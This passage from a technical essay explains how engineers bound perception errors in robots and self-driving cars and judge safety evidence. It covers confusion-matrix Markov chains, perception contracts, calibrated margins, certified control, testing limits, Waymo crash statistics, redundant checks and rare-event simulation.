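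The calculation depends on the 90%, so the detector's own miss rate also needs a bound. Engineers can easily limit its false alarms by calibrating it on familiar images. Limiting its misses is much harder, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything the robot has never seen. Engineers can, however, test specific changes. If the detector recognises all of 299 independent hazards photographed in strong glare, its miss rate for that kind of glare is below 1% with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to other changes, such as smoke. Once the engineers have these images, they could also use them to train and calibrate the classifier.

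In tests by Cao and Bansal, some unfamiliar images were harmless and some dangerous situations looked familiar. Cao and Bansal compared their method with an earlier latent safety filter that trains several prediction networks and treats a situation as unfamiliar when the networks disagree. On the slippery patch, the networks all made similar wrong predictions, so the disagreement score stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed. The score was about the same inside the patch as outside it. It also responded weakly when the robot arm received old images, probably because each image looked normal.

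The same detector did better when the robot arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. It flagged the motion as unfamiliar, and its filter prevented many of the failures. In a simulated task of putting a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, it had the fewest failures when the researchers altered the timing or delayed the images. However, it often stopped the arm from finishing. Its alarms switched control to the safety policy, which moved the arm into more unfamiliar positions and set off further alarms. The detector itself had caused a closed-loop shift, which a test on recorded images would not have revealed.

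Switching to a simpler filter is less disruptive than stopping the robot. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests that robots that interact with other agents switch to a conservative filter whenever their inferences are unreliable. The paper also warns that its conformal guarantee may not hold if those interactions change the data. The simpler filter would need its own evidence of safety from the situations where the robot would use it, since a filter that works well from the start of a run may not work when it takes over partway through.

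Checking prediction errors, as Cao and Bansal do, can reveal problems that an image detector misses, such as the slippery patch, but not an obstacle that both the world model and the camera fail to register. If the delivery robot approaches a very clean glass door, the model predicts an image of an empty corridor and the camera returns one, so the prediction error stays small until the robot hits the glass.

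## Combining perception error with the planner and the vehicle's dynamics

A safe-or-unsafe verdict depends on both what is in front of the robot and how well it brakes. If the delivery robot's brakes wear out or the floor gets wet, the engineers have to relabel their hazards and recalibrate.

Engineers who can model the rest of the system can train the network to output something narrower, such as the distance to the chair or whether the object ahead is a person. They then measure how wrong those outputs are and use the controller's rules and the equations of motion to calculate whether such errors lead to a collision. If the brakes change, they only need to repeat the calculation, but the result depends on the model being right. There are four main ways to combine the measured errors with the model.

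| Method | What engineers measure | What they must know | What can break the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | How often the network confuses each class or position with another | How the controller responds to every output, and how the robot then moves | Errors that persist from one image to the next |
| Perception contract | Whether the network's estimates stay within a tolerated region | The controller, the dynamics and the relevant conditions, such as weather | Conditions missing from the data |
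| Calibrated margin | How far the estimates can be from the truth | The dynamics, and a planner that is safe when its inputs are correct | Surroundings or routes unlike those used for calibration |
| Certified control | What the sensor can and cannot detect | The stopping distance, the smallest obstacle and how fast other things move | A fault that affects many sensor readings at once |

### From a confusion matrix to a collision probability

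A confusion matrix shows how often a network gives each possible label to objects of each true class. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses this matrix to build a Markov chain, a model that moves between a finite number of states with fixed probabilities. For each state of the car and each label the network might output, the method finds what the controller would do and which state the car would reach, then adds the label's probability to the probability of that move. Existing software can then compute how likely the car is to break a safety rule.

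Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian standing in its lane, and its camera takes three images before the car is too close to stop. If the network detects the pedestrian in any of them, the car stops and stays there. In tests, the network missed 20% of pedestrians at the distance of the first image, 10% at the second and 5% at the third.

| Car's position | If the network detects the pedestrian | If the network misses the pedestrian |
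|---|---|---|
| Far | stops (80%) | continues to middle (20%) |
| Middle | stops (90%) | continues to near (10%) |
| Near | stops (95%) | collides (5%) |

The car collides only if the network misses the pedestrian three times. If the errors are independent, the probability is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of pedestrians wear dark clothes in poor light, and the network misses them in every image. It detects all the others by the near point, but misses just enough of them earlier to keep the three miss rates at 20%, 10% and 5%. The test results are the same as before, but the collision probability is 5%, which is fifty times as high.

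Correlation between misses raises the risk here because a collision takes three misses. It lowered the risk for the delivery robot, which faced 30 hazards per run, because a single miss counted as a failure.

Engineers can fix the model by adding the cause of the persistent error to the state, with separate chains for pedestrians who are hard to see and those who are not. They must first identify the cause and label their test images with it. They could instead treat each approach as one example and measure how often the network misses the pedestrian in all three images. This accounts for any dependence between the errors, but they would need to repeat the test for a car that brakes differently or takes its images at other distances.

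Badithela and colleagues give the example of a road of 65 cells with a stretch of pavement next to cell 57. The car must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the pavement, and must not stop there otherwise. The network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as some other object with probability 2/15, and as an empty pavement with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by only one unit per step. It slows down for an object and speeds up for an empty pavement.

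A car that starts at a speed of 10 has just enough room to stop, so it must slow down at every step. For the first nine steps, "object" is as good a label as "pedestrian", because the car slows down either way. Only the tenth label has to be right. The probability of stopping is therefore

(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 8.9%.

The paper gives this product as 0.895, which is ten times too high. The calculation still illustrates an advantage of the method, its ability to separate errors that matter from errors that don't. It also shows that persistent errors can help, since the car would stop 67% of the time if the network kept its first label for the whole approach.

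Badithela and colleagues also varied the network's recall, the share of pedestrians that it detects. With higher recall and lower precision, the car stopped for more pedestrians but also stopped more often when nobody was there. Engineers therefore can't choose a network by either measure alone. The example is very simple, since the pedestrian never moves and the network is as accurate from far away as from close up.

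### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of analysis to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle. The aircraft should never be more than 8 metres from the line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

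It would be very hard to model how a taxiway looks in every kind of light and weather. Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this by replacing both the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. For each true position or heading, the table gives the probability of each estimate. They group the values into a few classes and fill in the table from 11,108 labelled images. These are the results for heading:

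| True heading class | Estimated as 0 | Estimated as 1 | Estimated as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| 1 | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| 2 | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The network classified 70% of the images correctly overall, including 96% of class 1 but only about half of class 2. The danger from these errors depends on how the controller steers after each kind of error and how many steps the aircraft has to recover, both of which the Markov chain includes.

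The zero in the table is a problem because a chain built directly from these percentages treats that error as impossible. The error did not occur in 2,101 images, but by the Clopper-Pearson calculation this shows only that its probability is below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also use a tool called FACT, which computes from the counts a confidence interval for the probability that the whole system is safe.

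The system also checks each image and rejects those on which the network is likely to be wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or switches to a fail-safe state. In the model, each image has an independent 17.9% chance of failing, so the probability of three failures in a row is about 0.6%. In fog the real figure could be close to 100%, since three images taken in quick succession will look much alike.

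Repeated rejections would mostly cause unnecessary stops. It would be more dangerous if glare caused the same steering error in image after image and the images still passed the check. The model would treat each error as independent of the last and underestimate how far the aircraft could drift. For simplicity, the model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, although the same glare could affect both. Păsăreanu and colleagues state two further assumptions, that the test images are representative and that conditions don't change over time. FACT's confidence intervals account for the limited number of images, but not for failures of any of these assumptions.

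*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems (2023)* studies the same taxiing system without probabilities. It treats the network's estimates as arbitrary and looks for assumptions about them under which the aircraft stays safe. This worst-case analysis automatically covers persistent errors. However, no controller can steer safely if the estimates can be anything, so engineers still need to show that the real network satisfies the assumptions.

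### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which estimates are acceptable in each true state. In the definition used by Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the contract M assigns to each state x a set of estimates M(x), and it has to meet two conditions:

- *Conformance*: in every state and condition covered by the contract, the network's estimate is in M(x).
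- *Correctness*: whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, its next action keeps the robot in a chosen set of safe states.

For example, the delivery robot needs 40 centimetres to stop and travels 10 centimetres between images, so it can safely drive on only if the chair is at least 50 centimetres away. Suppose its controller drives on when the estimated distance is at least 70 centimetres, and brakes otherwise. The contract then only has to require that the estimate be below 70 centimetres whenever the true distance is below 50.

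If the chair is at least 50 centimetres away, the robot can drive on or brake and will still be able to stop afterwards, so the estimate doesn't matter. If the chair is closer, the contract ensures that the robot brakes. By the same induction as for a perfect classifier, a robot that starts out able to stop in time never hits the chair.

This proof does not require errors to be rare or independent. The network can overestimate the distance by 15 centimetres in every image without causing a collision. Engineers who know the floor is wet can also update the calculation without new images, whereas a safe-or-unsafe classifier would need new labels. If the robot needs 65 centimetres to stop on the wet floor, it can safely keep driving only if the chair is at least 75 centimetres away. A threshold of 70 would then be too low even with perfect estimates, but raising it to 95 would restore the original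 20-centimetre allowance for error.

Engineers can often prove correctness because it concerns the controller and the dynamics, but they can usually only test conformance, which concerns images. Miao and colleagues note that earlier work on lane keeping proved correctness by analysing the controller's program but checked conformance on data.

### Correcting estimates while the robot drives

A robot cannot check the contract as it drives, because it doesn't know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate, they find all the states that could have produced it, choose the riskiest, and give the controller the values a perfect sensor would report in that state. If the delivery robot's estimate is 80 centimetres and the true distance could be anything from 45 to 90, the controller receives 45 and brakes.

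The corrected system is provably safe if the controller is safe with perfect estimates, the true state is always among the candidate states, and any action that is safe in the riskiest candidate is also safe in the less risky ones.

The third condition is reasonable for braking, since a robot that brakes for a chair at 45 centimetres is also safe if the chair is actually at 90. It is harder to meet for steering. A car near the left edge of its lane should steer right, but steering right would take it out of the lane if it were actually near the right edge. Miao and colleagues illustrate their risk score with the distance from the lane's centre, which is the same near either edge.

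The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Two standard networks, YOLO and LaneNet, detected the vehicle and the lane markings. The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all 54 when it had perfect estimates, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used the networks.

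The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe, or 73%. It increased the time the car took to finish by only 2.8% on average, so it didn't work simply by slowing the car down a lot. Miao and colleagues traced all 12 remaining failures to broken conformance, where the true state was not among the candidates.

The results depended heavily on the controller:

| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios without correction | Made safe by correction |
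|---|---|---|
| Modified Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Modified Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

The networks, roads and weather were the same for all three controllers, so the difference must come from how each one drove the car. The method learns the candidate states from about 5,000 examples recorded while one safe controller was driving. A controller that takes the car to other positions can therefore cause a closed-loop shift and break the contract.

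On test data, the true state was among the candidates 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires this in every image, but at that rate about nine in 100 images would be exceptions. The theorem therefore probably doesn't apply to most of the runs, including many of the safe ones. The 73% is a useful experimental result, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

### Enlarging obstacles by a calibrated margin

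Engineers can measure the errors and choose a margin large enough to cover them, instead of testing whether the errors stay within a fixed region. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perceive With Confidence* for a four-legged robot walking among chairs. A pretrained network draws a three-dimensional box around each chair it detects, and the robot enlarges every box by the same margin before planning its route.

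The margin is calibrated on a set of environments, such as 400 rooms, where the positions of the chairs are known. The detector runs from many viewpoints in each room, and the room's score is the smallest margin with which the boxes cover every chair from all of those viewpoints. The margin for new rooms is then a high score from this set. With 400 rooms, a 15% error level and 99% confidence, it would be roughly the 44th largest.

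With 99% confidence over the choice of calibration rooms, the enlarged boxes cover every chair from every viewpoint in at least 85% of new rooms. A planner that is safe when it knows where the obstacles are will then also be safe in those rooms.

Unlike a classifier's miss rate, a guarantee based on the worst viewpoint in each room holds however successive images are correlated, because each room counts only once. It also holds whatever route the robot takes, so engineers can change the planner without calibrating again. Nobody can test every viewpoint, so Dixit and colleagues use a fixed set of sampled positions that any planner could use, and strictly speaking the guarantee covers only those positions.

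The resulting margin was 0.73 metres on each side of a box, so at first the robot could pass between two chairs only if the gap was about 1.5 metres wider than the robot. The robot reduces this problem by combining images. If a point lies outside the enlarged boxes in any image so far, the robot treats it as free from then on. This is valid only if the boxes were right in every image, since one bad image could permanently erase a chair from the map. The guarantee therefore has to hold for all viewpoints at once, not just on average.

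Dixit and colleagues confirmed this by comparing their method with one that calibrates on the average over viewpoints, which gave a margin of only 2 centimetres. In all 30 test arrangements of four to eight real chairs, the averaging method wrongly marked occupied space as free, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials. With their method's 0.73-metre margin, the robot was safe in 90% of trials, against a target of 85%. These trials alone don't confirm that the method meets the target, because with three failures in 30, we can be 95% confident only that the robot is safe at least 76% of the time.

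The formal guarantee also depends on a margin calibrated in simulation, so it holds in a real room only if the simulated rooms are representative. The method also assumes that the robot's position is known and that nothing else moves. If somebody pushes a chair into space that the robot has already marked as free, the robot will not add the chair to its map.

### Planning around uncertainty in the robot's own state

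A robot that estimates its position from its camera needs a margin around itself. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) computes this margin and the robot's route together, so the robot can choose a route where it sees well.

Leeman and colleagues begin with a pretrained vision network and train a smaller one to compress its output into a few numbers, three for a simulated car. These numbers should be close to a linear function of the car's true state. They then fit a curve that bounds the error at each position, with a higher bound where something blocks the camera's view.

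The planner uses these limits to calculate a tube, a region around the planned route that the robot can't leave as long as every error stays within its limit. For a single position coordinate, the width of the tube on each side at step k is

wₖ = Σⱼ |φₖⱼ| bⱼ,

where bⱼ is the largest possible error at step j and φₖⱼ is the share of it that remains at step k after the controller's corrections. If each error is at most 5 centimetres and the controller halves its effect at every step, the tube is at most 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10 centimetres wide on each side. Where the error can be 20 centimetres, the tube widens towards 40. The whole tube has to avoid the obstacles, so it may be better for the robot to take a longer route with a clear view.

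The sum assumes that all the errors push the robot in the worst direction at once, so it covers persistent errors. But the proof requires a model of the robot's motion, and error limits that are never exceeded. One of these limits is on linearisation error, which arises because the planner approximates curved motion with straight lines.

Leeman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car crossing a car park, where a large patch blocked the overhead camera's view. They made 50 runs from each of 15 starting points. With the method, the car broke a constraint, for example by hitting an obstacle, in 1.6% of runs. The rate was 6.5% for a planner that ignored uncertainty when choosing its route and 56% for one that looked for clear views but left no safety margin. A simulated drone with an onboard camera broke no constraints.

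The car would also have had no violations if the theorem's assumptions had held, but at least two of them were doubtful in the experiment. The error limits were a fitted curve that allows some exceptions, and they covered 99% of test states when calibrated on 500 points. If exceptions were independent, a 30-step plan would have about a one-in-four chance of at least one. The experiments also left out linearisation error. Leeman and colleagues say they omitted it for simplicity because the tubes held in practice, but the car's violations suggest that the tubes didn't always hold.

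In a further test in an office, a small wheeled robot stayed within its tube and avoided the furniture in all three runs. Three successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 63%.

Moving the system to a new place may take little data. Leeman and colleagues say that a new environment requires only new limits, not a new network, and with only 50 calibration points, the limits for the simulated car covered 91.4% of test states. Training the original network took far more data, about 300,000 images with known states for the simulated car and 1,096 for the real robot.

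### Planning without a known state

Some tasks have no convenient set of state variables. For instance, it is hard to describe a rope's shape with a few numbers or to write down how it will move. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) extends the tube method to such tasks by planning in the latent space of a learned world model.

One latent-space method replaces each part of the known model with a learned one. A world model predicts the next latent state, and conformal prediction bounds the error of each prediction. To keep the probability that any step exceeds its bound to at most δ over a plan of T steps, the method uses the union bound and calibrates each step at δ/T. For a 10-step plan with δ = 10%, each step is calibrated at 1%.

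A small classifier marks latents as safe or unsafe, with a threshold calibrated on held-out unsafe images. The planner has to keep its whole tube inside the region marked safe and close to the latents in the calibration data, where the world model is more likely to be accurate.

The theorem states that the true latent stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. This doesn't guarantee that the robot is safe, because the classifier may be wrong about part of the tube. The classifier's calibration limits how often it accepts a randomly chosen unsafe image, but a planner searching for the best accepted route can find such images more often than random selection would. The method therefore still relies on the learned classifier to judge what is safe, and adds a calculation of where the robot might go.

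The theorem also assumes that the prediction error at each step is exchangeable with the calibration errors. This is doubtful, partly because the planner chooses its own actions, which may differ from the recorded ones. Staying close to familiar latents should reduce this problem, but it doesn't restore exchangeability. According to the paper's appendix, the calibration data also came from the same expert runs that trained the models, so the calibration errors may be smaller than the errors on new data.

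Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks, each with 35 random starts and goals. In the first, a two-jointed arm had to avoid a range of joint angles. In the second, a gripper had to move a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and in the third, two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table shows the share of runs that stayed safe. The comparison planner had the same constraints, including the one on familiar latents, but no tube.

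| Task | With the tube | Without the tube | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The tube makes a large difference in the two harder tasks, although after 35 safe runs the failure rate could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. The latent safety filter, of the kind Nakamura and colleagues introduced, did much worse. Nath and colleagues report that its learned safety value failed to distinguish safe from unsafe states in the rope task.

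These results are much better than one would expect from the theorem alone. The error level for the rope was 40%, so the strongest guarantee the theorem could give is a 60% chance of staying inside the tube. The theorem also covers only one plan of 5 or 10 steps, while the robot makes a new plan after each action. Planning took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds per step, too slow for the delivery robot, which makes ten decisions a second. The team also moved a real rope with two robot arms, but only to test the basic planner without the safety constraints.

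### Certified control

The methods above all need some evidence about how wrong the network can be. Certified control, which Daniel Jackson and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars in 2021, aims to make safety independent of the network's accuracy. The planner can use any network, but it must submit a certificate with each proposed action, a selection of sensor readings meant to show that the action is safe. A small, separate program checks the certificate, and the robot brakes if the check fails. This checker can be simple enough for engineers to verify its code mathematically, even though finding good evidence may take a complicated program.

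Suppose the delivery robot also has a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. To drive on, it needs 50 centimetres of clear floor ahead. The planner submits a set of lidar readings, and the checker confirms three things:

- The readings are recent and really came from the sensor.
- Every beam travelled beyond the 50-centimetre strip before it hit something.
- The gaps between neighbouring beams are narrower than the smallest obstacle that matters, such as a 3-centimetre chair leg.

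If the planner's network fails to recognise a chair, the planner may still propose driving into it, but can't produce a valid certificate for that route. The beams that hit the chair are too short to pass the check, and leaving them out creates a gap that is too wide to pass. The checker uses geometry instead of a learned verdict, so it doesn't need to recognise chairs. Even a planner that searches through thousands of routes can't find an unsafe one that passes unless the sensor readings are misleading.

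However, the readings can be misleading. Laser beams can pass through a clean glass door and return from the wall behind it, in which case the certificate would be valid but the action would be dangerous. Submitting more beams would not help, because they would all be wrong for the same reason. The checker also needs the correct stopping distance, and refusing an action helps only if the backup works.

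The check becomes much stricter when people are moving. The robot takes 0.65 seconds to stop, or 0.75 seconds if it drives one more step first. In 0.75 seconds, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers about 1.1 metres. To rule out a collision while the robot is moving, the checker would need evidence that another 1.1 metres is clear on either side of the strip. Few office corridors are that wide, so the robot would have to drive more slowly or the engineers would have to make assumptions about how people behave.

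A robot that has only a camera cannot use this certificate, because a pixel records colour and brightness but not distance. A network could estimate the distances, but the checker would then depend on those estimates, so engineers would again need to bound the network's errors, for example with a contract or a calibrated margin.

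## Judging whether the evidence supports a safety claim

A safety target for a machine usually limits how often something goes seriously wrong, for instance to once in a million hours of operation. An assessor, who might work for a regulator, an insurer or a customer, must decide whether the evidence about a classifier supports such a target. The assessor first works out what miss rate the target requires.

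### From a target to a miss rate

Suppose the delivery robot now has a better nominal policy, so only one proposed action in a thousand is a hazard. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 decisions and meets 36 hazards an hour. If it may miss at most one hazard in a million hours, its miss rate can be no higher than

1 / (36 × 1,000,000) ≈ 0.000000028,

or about 3 in 100 million. By the calculation that gave 299 hazards for a 1% miss rate, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 108 million independent hazards without a miss.

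The table shows how often this robot would miss a hazard at the levels in some of the studies described earlier.

| Miss rate | Where it comes from | Time between missed hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Kim and colleagues' target for the rice bottle | 14 minutes |
| 2% | Mootz and colleagues' target in the maze | 83 minutes |
| 0.05% | Bound for Chen and colleagues' traffic predictor | 56 hours |
| 0.0000028% | The target above | 1,000,000 hours |

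These figures come from different tasks, so the last column only gives a sense of scale. But even the strictest published bound is about 18,000 times the target.

The target may be stricter than it needs to be, because many missed hazards hurt nobody. If it refers to injuries, the calculation becomes

required miss rate = permitted injuries per hour / (hazards per hour × share of missed hazards that cause an injury).

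If one missed hazard in 100 causes an injury, the permitted miss rate rises to about 3 in a million, and 1.1 million test hazards are enough. But the engineers also need evidence for the one-in-100 figure. It may be easier to reduce the share of misses that cause injury than to improve the classifier, for example by padding the robot or halving its speed, which cuts impact energy to a quarter.

At 36 hazards an hour, a robot would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years, to meet 108 million hazards. This time doesn't depend on how common hazards are. If the robot met ten times as many an hour, the permitted miss rate would be ten times lower, so the test would need ten times as many hazards and take just as long.

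### Why testing alone is not enough

Two papers from 1993 set out this problem for conventional software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second and may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. It processes 360,000 inputs in that time, so the permitted failure probability for each is

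10⁻⁹ / 360,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A program that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Systems that receive inputs rarely are easier to test, because tests can supply the inputs much faster than normal use does. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the same target needs only 16 days of testing. A visual classifier processing 1,000 stored images a second could similarly be tested on 108 million hazards in 30 hours, but somebody would first have to find that many different hazards and label them correctly.

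Correcting each failure as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. In a command and control system discussed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so later corrections remove only rare ones.

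Littlewood and Strigini add that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures can show that it hasn't. This is a particular concern for a learned classifier, because retraining can change weights throughout the network. For example, a network retrained to recognise glass doors may become worse at recognising chair legs.

They also calculate what a test without failures shows. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

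t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

### The record of a driverless fleet

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to assess the injury rate.

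Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate and are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
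|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Even three crashes are enough to set a useful upper bound. With 95% confidence, the rate of crashes that cause serious injury or death is below 0.029 per million miles, about a seventh of the human rate. If the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, they drove for about 11 million hours, and the bound is 0.7 such crashes per million hours. So a complete vehicle can meet a target of one per million hours, but its operator can demonstrate this only after millions of hours of driving among the public.

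The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injury, so these figures could include zero to three fatal crashes. Even if there were none, the upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A single fatal crash would raise that limit to at least 1.75. The national rate is only a rough comparison, since it includes motorways and rural roads.

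The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, independently examined an earlier period. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 involving highly automated vehicles from several companies. At that time, companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found that only 22% met this standard. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of the crashes that met this standard involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles in the period.

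Waymo's crash rate in this study was 68% lower than human drivers'. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but 50 million miles without a death shows only that the fatality rate is below 6 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human rate.

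Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president as calling the cars safer "on a limited scale". The results don't extend to driving in snow, which is rare in these cities, or to other companies' vehicles. They also don't measure any component's miss rate, because a car can miss a hazard without crashing, and another driver can cause a crash that no classifier could prevent.

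Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses a safety case, which is a structured argument with supporting evidence, to decide whether the version is safe enough. It does not base this decision on its crash record. An assessor of a new product also has to rely on a safety case, because the product has no crash record yet.

### Adding a second check

One way to reduce the amount of testing is to add a second, different check and make the robot brake if either one rejects the action. If two checks err independently and each misses one hazard in 6,000, both miss the same hazard once in

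6,000 × 6,000 = 36 million,

which meets the target. Testing each check takes about 22,000 hazards without a miss, using 97.5% confidence for each to get 95% overall. That is far fewer than 108 million.

The saving depends on the checks being independent. Suppose each check misses 0.1% of hazards, so independent checks would both miss one in a million. Now suppose that 1% of hazards are hard to recognise, such as thin chair legs in poor light. Each check misses 10% of these and none of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 0.1%. But the two checks both miss

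1% × 10% × 10% = 0.01%

of hazards, or one in 10,000, a hundred times as many as expected. In the worst case they fail on exactly the same hazards, perhaps because they share a camera, and the second check doesn't help at all.

In the first case, neither check influences the other, and they err independently on each hard hazard. They still fail together more often than their separate error rates would suggest, because the same hazards are hard for both. Littlewood and Strigini give this as one reason separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

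Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Finding out whether two very reliable checks fail independently takes as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and have about a 92% chance of never seeing a joint failure.

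A second check is still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions gives some gain in reliability over using a single one. But an assessor should credit only the measured joint miss rate. If at least one of the two checks catches each of 10,000 independent hazards, the joint miss rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The assessor should also ask how often the robot refuses safe actions, since it now brakes whenever either check raises a false alarm.

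### Counting repeated views

The robot also sees most obstacles more than once. If it takes several images of a chair before it has to brake, a rejection in any of them will prevent the collision. Multiplying the miss rates for the separate images can greatly underestimate the chance of missing an obstacle in all of them, because one cause can hide it in every image, as in the earlier example of pedestrians in dark clothes.

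Engineers can avoid this error by counting obstacles instead of images. Suppose the robot's 36 hazards an hour come from four obstacles, each seen nine times, and the classifier recognises each obstacle either every time or never. To meet the target, the classifier can then miss at most one obstacle in 4 million, which is nine times less strict than the limit per image. But the test requires 12 million different obstacles, and the robot meets only four an hour, so the engineers still need 3 million hours of driving.

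### Simulating rare events

A simulator can produce dangerous situations much faster than driving does. With *importance sampling*, engineers make a rare condition common in the simulator and then correct for it. Suppose glare affects one hazard in 1,000, and the classifier misses 2% of those hazards but no others. Its overall miss rate is

0.1% × 2% = 0.002%.

With ordinary sampling, engineers would need a million hazards to see about 20 misses. If half of their simulated hazards have glare, they need only 2,000. But the miss rate they calculate depends on how common glare is where the robot works. In a building with large west-facing windows, glare might affect 20 times as many hazards, which would make the miss rate 20 times as high.

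Another technique, *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. Engineers run many simulations, keep those in which the robot gets closest to an obstacle, and start new ones from copies of those situations. If there are six steps and 10% of simulations pass each one, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. In the ideal case, 10,000 simulations per step would estimate this probability with a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary simulation would need about 185 million runs for the same precision.

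Splitting works best when danger builds up gradually. A classifier's errors may not arise that way, since a classifier could recognise a chair reliably in front of every carpet except one. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that software can fail on a particular combination of inputs without being under any obvious stress.

Both techniques also measure the failure rate in the simulator, so engineers need separate evidence that its images and events resemble real ones. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) warn in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a "photo-realistic" image is not necessarily realistic.

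### Relying on earlier evidence

An assessor may have good reasons to trust a system before seeing any test results, and can combine this trust with the results using Bayes' theorem. In a simple case of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the assessor starts by believing that the system has an even chance of running for b hours without a failure. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure, the b hours become b + t₀ hours. To reach a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the assessor would have to start at 999,000, so almost all the confidence would come from the initial belief.

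A manufacturer's earlier successes rarely justify such a strong belief. If an assessor starts with no opinion and all n products made with the manufacturer's method have been safe, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. This formula assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones.

Conventional software sometimes allows a stronger argument, because a small, carefully written program might have no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and believes that, if it isn't, it fails on 1% of inputs. After 459 tests without a failure, the chance that it fails on the next input is about one in 90,000. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that this argument can work for neural networks, because their failures are so easy to find that no one could believe a network is perfect.

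### What standards and regulators ask for

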